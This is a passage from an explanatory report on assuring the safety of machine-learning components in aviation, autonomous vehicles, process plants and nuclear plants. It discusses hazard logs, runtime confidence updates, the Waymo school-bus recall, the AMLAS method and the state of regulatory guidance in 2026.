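| Operating conditions | Daylight, 12 named airports, up to half the paint missing | Unchanged |
| Closing test | 1,500 independent approaches to worn signs, no misses | Replay of the same approaches, 3 misses |
| What the test supports, with 95% confidence | Fewer than 2 misses in 1,000 approaches to worn signs | Fewer than about 5 in 1,000 |
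| Events that reopen it | New model or image software, worse wear, a new airport, a missed worn sign in service | Unchanged |
| Status | Closed | Reopened |

If one sign in 20 is worn, the original result puts the upper limit on misses from worn signs at 1 in 10,000 approaches overall, half the detector's target. After retraining, that limit is about 2.6 in 10,000, which exceeds the whole target.

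Version 4 may still be the safer network. Suppose one approach in 50 is in low sun, where Version 3 missed 1 sign in 100 and Version 4 misses 1 in 1,000. In 10,000 approaches, low sun then accounts for 2 misses with Version 3 and 0.2 with Version 4. Adding the measured rate for worn signs brings Version 4 to about 1.2. The team might reasonably release Version 4 and keep the worn-sign entry open, or train again with both kinds of image, a choice that a single overall score would not have shown.

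### Indicators from the field

A hazard log entry can be reopened only if someone notices the event that should reopen it. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims in the safety case. A measurement that crosses its threshold is evidence against the claim. These indicators can be lagging, such as accidents, which reveal a problem after the harm, or leading, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, which may rise before anyone gets hurt.

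For the sign detector, the airline could count the mapped signs that aircraft pass without an alert. A fleet making 15,000 approaches a month would miss three signs a month on average if it exactly met its target. An alarm set at seven misses a month would sound about once in 30 months even if the miss rate stayed the same. If drift doubled that rate, the alarm would have a 39% chance of sounding in any month and would take two and a half months to sound on average.

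Counting misses separately for each sign can reveal a local problem sooner. Suppose 100 aircraft pass each sign every month. If misses are independent, an alarm set at two misses of the same sign would produce false alarms about as rarely as the other indicator. If the network always misses a particular sign, the alarm would go off after only two aircraft have passed it. Both indicators need an accurate map, because the network's output does not include the signs it fails to recognise.

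### Updating confidence during operation

Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases" in 2015, in which operators keep revising their confidence in a system's safety as data arrive. Denney and Pai later used counts from operation to update Bayesian probabilities and recalculate the risk. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) proposes a rule that responds more sharply to unfavourable data. Like Herd and Burton's adjustment for doubtful test data, the rule uses subjective logic's measures of belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

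Herd and Heinemann tried the rule in a driving simulator on a learned detector of traffic cones. In earlier tests, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts gave a belief of 0.956, and they then added some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data. During a drive, a monitor recorded a violation whenever the detector missed at least half the cones within a set distance. The monitor turned each group of ten frames into a new opinion.

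The rule first adds the new evidence to the old, as ordinary counting would. It then applies a penalty by moving some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from those ten frames. In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another. Belief fell immediately and recovered slowly, ending lower than it started but with less uncertainty. Belief rose during a stretch without violations. Some uncertainty remained after a short night drive because it produced too little evidence.

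The invented example below shows how much the penalty matters. It assumes the penalty is a simple proportion of the belief, as Herd and Heinemann describe it.

| Evidence | Belief from counting alone | Belief with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 95 good frames and 5 violations before operation | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Ten more frames, including one violation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| A further 140 frames without a violation | 0.97 | 0.93 |

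The immediate drop in belief is useful because the violation barely changes an estimate based on counting alone. The recovery is less reassuring, because at ten frames a second, 14 seconds of easy driving would restore the original belief even though nobody had done anything about hidden cones. A log entry opened for the violation should therefore stay open until someone has investigated the cause, even if belief has recovered.

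Over a longer period the penalty has the opposite fault. If one frame in every 100 violated the threshold, belief would fall to about 0.11 after 10,000 frames, even though the detector's performance had stayed the same throughout. Counting alone would give 0.99. Herd and Heinemann state that they chose responsiveness over exact Bayesian updating, and the result suits an alarm better than a fault tree, which needs a probability.

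They also assume that successive groups of frames are independent, and acknowledge that the thresholds may need a lot of tuning. The simulator gave the monitor the position of every cone, which a vehicle in service would need to get from another source.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended. Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to do so in 2025 and 2026.

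In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation after a media report of an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency considered it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

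Waymo explained one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted that December. Its software already had a rule for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

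| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the changed predictions |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known event of this kind, which Waymo finds through field monitoring |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and identify the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
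| 5–17 November | All 3,067 affected cars receive the fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

The recall report does not specify whether the prediction method was a learned component, so the case cannot show the effect of retraining alone, but it does show that a change elsewhere in the system can reopen a closed question. The rule about priority vehicles already existed, and according to Waymo the behaviour appeared only when the predictions the rule used changed. A change impact analysis could have traced the link from the predictions to the rule, but working out which predictions would change, and in which scenes, would have been much harder.

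The fix stopped the cars from giving that rule priority over waiting for the bus. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

### Whether the hazard recurred

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped buses. On 19 December, a camera in Austin, Texas, recorded one slowing but not stopping completely while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). The Austin school district had counted 19 incidents by early December, and the count had reached 23 by late January, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

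An incident on 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), states that the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

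The hazard was the same, but the cause now included a person's mistake and a design that let the answer decide what the car did. A log with one entry for "passing a stopped school bus" would have shown the hazard as closed in November. Separate entries for each cause would have kept the problem visible:

| Cause | Reasonable status in late January 2026 |
|---|---|
| The rule about priority vehicles overrides waiting for the bus | Fixed, with monitoring to confirm it |
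| A remote assistant gives the wrong answer | Open |
| The car slows but does not stop, as on 19 December | Open, cause not public |
| Incidents before the August release, if any | Open until their dates and causes are known |

Atlanta's schools had reported six incidents since May 2025 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). The last row matters because any of these that happened before the August release must have had a cause other than the one in the recall.

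NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The period after that date was much longer, so this does not show that the fix made matters worse. In Austin the count rose more slowly after early December, although winter holidays and changes in traffic could explain part of that. The agency's new inquiry will try to identify the causes of the later incidents. Waymo responded that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). However, citations are an incomplete count of incidents, because a bus without a camera may record nothing.

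### Whether fleet data finds causes faster

Supporters of learned systems can reply that operators of a connected fleet learn about its hazards far sooner than operators in conventional industries do. The Waymo case partly supports this. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last car's update, and installing the update took 12 days. The owner of a single chemical plant might wait decades to see a rare failure twice. Engineers can also test a proposed fix by replaying a car's recordings, but they cannot replay a pipe rupture this way.

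Finding a problem quickly depends on having an indicator for the right event. If a car's software misinterprets a scene and the car wrongly moves, it may not brake hard or report low confidence. Waymo says its own monitoring found the first event, but a media report prompted the federal investigation, and cameras on school buses documented the violations in Austin. Those cameras were valuable because they did not depend on the car's interpretation of the scene.

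General accident statistics are a poor substitute for such an indicator. Waymo told *The Independent* that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the company also claimed to be safer than human drivers around school buses. Both claims could be true while a particular cause remained unresolved. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Koopman criticises the company for responding with such statements to a problem that had occurred dozens of times.

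A shared release also spreads a mistake to every car that installs it. Digital Trends' *Waymo’s driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin* gives a harmless example, in which 64 of the fleet's 83 parking citations in the city involved tow-away zones. Human drivers do not all start making the same new mistake in the same month. Installing a release on a few cars first would limit the damage, but those few would take longer than the whole fleet to encounter a rare event.

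Frequent updates also reduce the value of accumulated experience. Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. The August release was in wide use for only about seven weeks before the fix began to replace it, and at its usual rate the fleet would have driven roughly 14 million miles in that time. The earlier miles could not have revealed a behaviour that appeared only with that release. Assessors can still use earlier experience as evidence where replay or other tests show that an update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, but they have to gather new evidence for the rest.

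## The case for the same, extended or different treatment

Safety engineers broadly agree that tests cover only the conditions sampled and that retraining can undo earlier fixes. They disagree about what this means for safety assessment. Some would assess a learned component under the rules that already apply to every other part of an aircraft or plant. Others would keep those rules but ask for additional evidence. Still others would accept or reject the component mainly on its measured risk. Few people hold any of these positions without qualification, and arguments for different positions often share a premise.

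### The same treatment

Supporters of the same treatment start from the claim that hazards belong to systems, not technologies. A missing No Entry alert is equally severe whether a neural network or a radio beacon failed to produce it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) maintains that nobody can make a safety claim about a learned component without knowing the system it serves, its role there, the environment and the hazards. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) likewise denies that safety is an intrinsic property of an AI-based system.

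A functional hazard assessment can cover a new task for the crew if the team remembers to list it. That is a reply to critics who might object that a new technology changes what people have to do. In its report for the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the consultancy Adelard warns that operators may have to diagnose an AI system's failures as they emerge, which few operators have to do for a beacon.

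Supporters point out that conventional programs also contain design errors of unknown frequency. Aviation's software guidelines assign these errors no probability, and regulators accept the programs anyway. It would be inconsistent to reject a network merely because it also has an unknown number of errors.

The IET gives a reason for treating AI-enabled systems differently from aircraft and process plants. Safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system behaves deterministically and safely across all its functions. AI developers use methods very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so they cannot show that their systems comply with established good practice and must make other safety arguments.

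A reviewer cannot read a neural network's rules, and this is probably a bigger obstacle to giving AI the same treatment as conventional systems than non-determinism is. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European standards group for AI in aviation, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software, but that does not apply to frozen networks, whose weights no longer change.

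Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept this difference but still apply the classical rules, which require engineers to understand almost completely how a critical component behaves. They consider that infeasible for machine learning, so they would avoid letting safety depend on the learned component. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also wants the old standard to apply. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers "black box" systems unsuitable where people must be able to scrutinise outputs and investigate failures, and it sees no reason to accept less control or understanding because a system is labelled "AI". Treating AI the same as older systems can therefore be stricter than extending the rules or adopting different ones.

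Treating AI-enabled systems the same way as conventional ones does not have to keep learned components out of aircraft, because designers can confine them behind a simple conventional guard. This does not work if the guard would have to interpret the same scene as the learned component. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest placing less trust in each learned component, for example by combining different ones or by restricting each to very narrow operating conditions.

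The guard for the No Entry alert is the pilots' own lookout, so an assessor can set fairly modest requirements for the network only if pilots keep looking out once they have the alert.

### Extended treatment

Most current guidance on AI keeps the established duties and adds to the evidence that developers must provide. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) states in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and that the agency's work concentrates on the additional evidence, controls and oversight AI needs.

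The existing duty to identify hazard causes is still useful for AI-enabled systems, even though assessors cannot list every scene that a network will misread. Teams assessing conventional systems have never produced complete lists of causes either, and a recorded doubt about whether a network can read worn signs is useful even if other doubts are missing.

The case for extra evidence depends on a second premise, that the established methods can show less when a component is learned. One way to test this is to see where a learned component falls short of a statement of what software safety requires. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, drew such a statement from existing standards and best practice, and they regard it as constant across industries and projects. It is now known as the "4+1" principles, because four concern the software itself and one concerns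 how much confidence the other four require. The right-hand columns apply the principles to two versions of the No Entry alert.

| Principle | Program that uses a map of closed taxiways | Learned sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements cover the software's contribution to hazards | Engineers derive them from the failure conditions | The same |
| Detailed requirements preserve the original intent | Reviewers compare each detailed requirement with the one above it | Images and labels supply much of the detail, so reviewers have less text to compare |
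| The software satisfies its requirements | Reviewers read the code and testers run it | Testers can only sample the possible scenes |
| Developers find and control hazardous behaviour that the design introduces | Reviewers look for faults such as an overflow or an outdated map | Developers look for shortcuts, but must first suspect them |
| Confidence matches the software's contribution to risk | The development assurance level sets the rigour | The level sets the rigour, but the same rigour gives less confidence |

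The requirement to trace software to hazards applies unchanged to AI-enabled systems, since engineers do that work before anyone chooses a neural network. Less of the existing approach carries over at later stages, and the least carries over for hazardous behaviour that the design introduces.

The comparison slightly favours the conventional program because reading a map is easier than reading a sign. Only some of the difference is due to learning, since a sign detector programmed by hand would also have vague requirements.

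Stroeve and colleagues see the weakness as a matter of degree. Fault trees and failure modes and effects analyses came from work on physical parts that break, and they have known limits when applied to software and human behaviour. Those limits already apply to systems without AI, but machine learning may make their effects worse.

### The York method

Extended treatment also depends on new activities being able to make up for the lost evidence. The most fully developed proposal is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. AMLAS extends existing practice, since it takes its safety requirements from a conventional hazard analysis and produces a safety case, a form of argument that the nuclear, rail and defence industries already use. However, Paterson and colleagues describe the established methods for assuring software as not applicable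 to learned components, which could support different treatment.

AMLAS has six stages, which engineers carry out alongside development. Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a template that sets out a claim, the smaller claims that support it and the evidence each one needs, with blanks for the details of the system. The following steps apply AMLAS to the sign detector as an invented example.

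1. **Scoping.** The team takes the safety requirement for the alert from the hazard analysis and records the detector's role, including the assumption that pilots look out for signs themselves.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns this into requirements on the network and shows that the two are equivalent. These would have to include the target for whole approaches as well as Pai's limit per image.
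3. **Data.** The team specifies what the images must contain, such as worn signs and low sun, and justifies the choice. AMLAS treats the data as a way of encoding the specification.
4. **Learning.** The team explains its choice of network and training method.
5. **Verification.** Testers check the requirements with inputs that the developers did not use in training.
6. **Deployment.** The team shows that the detector still meets the system's safety requirements in the aircraft, with the real camera and computer.

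After a failure at one stage, the team goes back to an earlier one. If the testers find that the network misses signs in low sun, the team may have to change the requirement as well as collect more images.

Paterson and colleagues give the example of a road sign detector, which can recognise a sign correctly and still cause harm by putting it in the wrong place. A car that applies an exit lane's sign to the motorway might stop in fast traffic. A requirement that covers only recognition would miss this hazard cause. The No Entry detector could raise a false alert in the same way when it detects a sign for the next taxiway.

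Filling in every blank in the patterns would not show that the images cover everything that matters. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can supply all possible inputs to a vision system in an open environment. A neat argument could make weak evidence look stronger than it is. But a written claim such as "the images cover all common kinds of wear" gives a reviewer something definite to challenge, when they might otherwise see only a high test score.

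Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. These show that engineers can apply the method, but not how many extra hazard causes they find with it. AMLAS is mainly for components trained in advance on labelled data, and it needs people who can judge both safety arguments and training data. According to Stroeve and colleagues, a US National Academies committee found in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that safety engineering and machine learning have different methods, standards and cultures.

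### Different treatment

If process rigour cannot show that a network's learned function is correct, regulators could instead accept the network when its measured residual risk, the risk left after all protective measures, is low enough. Pai comes close to this position by giving the network a failure probability, although he expects regulators to demand rigour too. Waymo reasoned similarly when it answered criticism over school buses by pointing to its overall crash record.

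Stroeve and colleagues support part of the premise about rigour. They note that assurance levels set requirements for how engineers develop a system, but do not provide a way to assess in detail whether a particular operation with advanced automation is safe enough.

That is equally true of conventional software, so it does not by itself justify a different rule for networks. Supporters of different treatment must also argue that developers put networks into service knowing that errors remain. Somebody then has to decide how many errors are acceptable, and that decision is hard to make without a number.

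Whether testing can measure a failure rate well enough depends on the target. About 15,000 approaches without a miss can support the minor grade, but no practical test can confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours. A regulator who accepted only measured risk would therefore have to refuse any component, learned or conventional, whose failure alone could be catastrophic. Most supporters would probably accept that for learned components and confine them to less critical functions. Refusing the flight control software already in service would be much harder to accept.

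Even a reliable measurement may not be enough to justify accepting a system. Suppose an airline's fleet approaches No Entry signs 180,000 times a year and the detector misses 36, exactly the target rate of 2 in 10,000. All 36 misses happen at one sign, which the detector never recognises because it stands in front of a red wall. The average meets the target, but repainting the wall would prevent every miss. British law requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so meeting the target would not excuse leaving the wall as it is.

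Regulators could set a target for each airport, but testing all 12 to the same standard would take 180,000 approaches, a full year of the fleet's flying. By then the developers might have retrained the network, which would require new evidence. Measured risk, like conventional service experience, works best when both the component and its environment change slowly.

### Whether conventional practice is a good enough standard

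All three positions use conventional practice as a reference point, but its record gives some reason to doubt that it is a good one. Seven expert teams gave widely different estimates of accident frequencies at the same ammonia plant, and in Leong's view assessors often lose track of doubts. Treating a learned component the same way may repeat these faults along with the strengths.

Aircraft designs stay the same for years, which gives engineers time to correct a weak hazard study. A neural network that changes every few months gives them less time. A standard of assessment that is tolerable for a pump may therefore be too weak for the network, even though aircraft rarely crash.

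The criticism is also too broad if applied to all conventional methods. Failure records are a sound basis for estimating how often a common valve sticks. The weak parts are the search for causes and the use of judgement where data are lacking. Assessments of learned components depend most on these parts, so better methods for them would help both kinds of system.

Raising the standard only for learned components could make systems less safe. In an invented example, a map-based alert misses 1 in 100 closed taxiways because airports send updates late. A camera with a neural network misses 5 in 10,000, which is 20 times better but fails its target of 2 in 10,000. Because the alert is graded minor, a manufacturer could install the map-based system without a probability calculation and never discover how often it misses a closure. If a regulator required that calculation only for the network,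 the better system would be kept out.

### Effort in proportion to severity

Some engineers would let the severity of a failure, rather than the technology, decide how much assurance work to do. Development assurance levels already follow this principle, and EASA extends it to AI, where it wants the effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI-based system. A manufacturer might then do little assurance work on a learned No Entry alert and a great deal on a conventional program that controls the elevators.

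The FAA's scale only partly supports this argument. The FAA accepts minor failure conditions about a million times as often as catastrophic ones, as if a catastrophe were roughly a million times as bad. If so, a function that fails 100 times as often as its objective allows causes about the same expected harm however severe each failure is. Effort should then go to the functions whose failure rates might exceed their objectives by the largest factor. That factor can be large for a learned component because so little is known about its errors.

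However, a minor function's failure rate can exceed its objective only by a limited factor. At two signs per four-hour flight, a detector that missed every sign would fail 0.5 times an hour, 500 times its objective of once in 1,000 hours. A catastrophic failure condition that occurred once in 100,000 hours would exceed its objective 10,000-fold, and a test of a few thousand hours would probably not reveal it. Severity is therefore a good guide to the worst that can happen, but not to how much assessors will learn from a given amount of work.

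The grade also has to be right, and the alert's grade depends on how pilots behave. EASA's addition of reliance to the test helps with this, provided someone measures how much crews rely on the alert after they have used it for a while.

### Aviation guidance in late 2026

Aviation authorities have so far published proposals and plans for learned components, but no final rules. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

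The proposal covers Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which cooperates with them and may act automatically under their oversight. The No Entry alert would be Level 1, and a version that also applied the brakes would be at least Level 2. According to a summary on the aviation website 120magl, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety.

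In June 2026 the agency also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which gives non-binding technical guidance. EASA (2026) added Level 3, in which people may be remote or absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Comments closed on 12 August.

In its conference paper, EASA suggests questions for regulators to ask developers, several of which concern uncertainty. Developers should identify the limits of the operational domain and explain how they know that their data represent it. They should show that the model performs well enough, generalises to new inputs and tolerates disturbances, which in practice requires numbers. After deployment, somebody must watch for declining performance, drift in the data and unexpected behaviour. EASA also asks whether the role expected of people is realistic in abnormal operations, which would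 have been a relevant question for the 737 MAX.

EASA expects less evidence where someone else checks the result. A software tool may need no approval if people verify its output fully and independently, but if they use the output unchecked, the tool needs a level of assurance that matches the risk. Checking the output is another form of confinement, and either a person or a second program can do it.

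The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in 2024, is a plan and sets no requirements for manufacturers. It separates "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and proposes starting with low-risk uses. A manufacturer that uses learned AI for a No Entry alert still has to satisfy the FAA's ordinary system safety rules, which apply whatever the technology.

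Both authorities have been waiting for an industry standard that SAE in the US and EUROCAE in Europe are writing together, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. A public consultation in August and September 2025 described it as a process standard for products implementing AI (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025)). Its working title is now narrower and refers to "development and assurance considerations" for machine learning. On 2 October 2026 it was still a draft, with a target date of 31 December (*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026)). The first issue is to cover models trained before service, and it adds steps for data and training to the existing processes for systems and software. EUROCAE plans a separate study of what reinforcement learning would require, with a target date of June 2027.

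There is little operating experience against which to test any of this guidance. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, had said the agency might certify an AI-based traffic detector early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once it was in service. In July, Stroeve and colleagues still described AI in cockpits and air traffic control rooms as being in research and development.

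### Functional safety and nuclear guidance

Process plants have an older and more cautious standard, IEC 61508. Its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. The automatic shut-off on the storage tank needs level 2, so its designers could not easily justify a program that repaired its own faults by learning. The advice does not mention learned perception, which was much less capable at the time. IEC committees were preparing a third edition in 2025.

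ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, fills some of the gap by sorting AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop under existing functional safety standards, such as a small model whose outputs they can all check. Class II covers technology for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can name the properties the system needs and find methods to achieve them. Class III covers technology for which engineers cannot identify such properties and methods. The report also grades how AI is used, from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that designers have isolated so that it cannot affect safety.

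The sign detector would probably belong to Class II at best. Its class depends on whether the team can name every property that matters, which is uncertain because the network may respond to features nobody has thought of. A technical report is only informative, so it doesn't require anyone to quantify or track anything. ISO and IEC have been working on a specification, TS 22440, to turn the report's ideas into requirements, but it was also still in draft in 2025.

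Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and leaves the methods to the operator, who must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. ONR published its strategic approach to AI in April 2024 and a joint paper with the US and Canadian regulators that September. Adelard's March 2026 report, which is advice to ONR and not ONR policy, recommends studying the whole system, including the people, before analysing the hazards of the AI component. It calls the component analysis "very difficult", because developers seldom specify the expected behaviour fully and nobody can follow how the model reaches its decisions.

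The report also notes that many proposed uses of AI in the nuclear industry are in design and maintenance, where the output may be easier to verify. It predicts that off-the-shelf products will contain more and more code written by language models. Engineers can read this code even though a learned model wrote it, so the case for treating it like other software is much stronger than for a network that reads signs.

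| Guidance | Status | Uncertainty to identify, quantify or track | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules and concept paper | Consultations closed in March and August 2026 | Identify gaps in data and operating limits; measure performance and robustness; track drift | Reportedly outside the first proposal |
| FAA roadmap | First issued in 2024, a plan only | Left to later guidance; ordinary system safety rules still apply | Separate treatment from frozen models |
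| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in October 2026 | Identify data and operating conditions; verify model performance | Outside the planned first issue |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition; third edition in preparation in 2025 | Quantify random hardware failures; control design errors through techniques; assess each modification | Advice against AI fault correction from level 2 upwards |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 | Report published in 2024; specification in draft in 2025 | Identify the properties that existing standards do not secure | No requirement in the report |
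| ONR | Papers from 2024; Adelard's advice from 2026 | Operator must justify the risk; Adelard recommends analysing the system first | Probably infeasible to assure in most cases, according to Adelard |

The authorities agree most closely about learning in service. Adelard explains that it is difficult to assess because assessors would have to show that every change the system could make to its own behaviour is safe. If a sign detector adjusted itself after each taxi, assessors would have no fixed version to test, and a closed entry in the hazard log might no longer describe the network in use.
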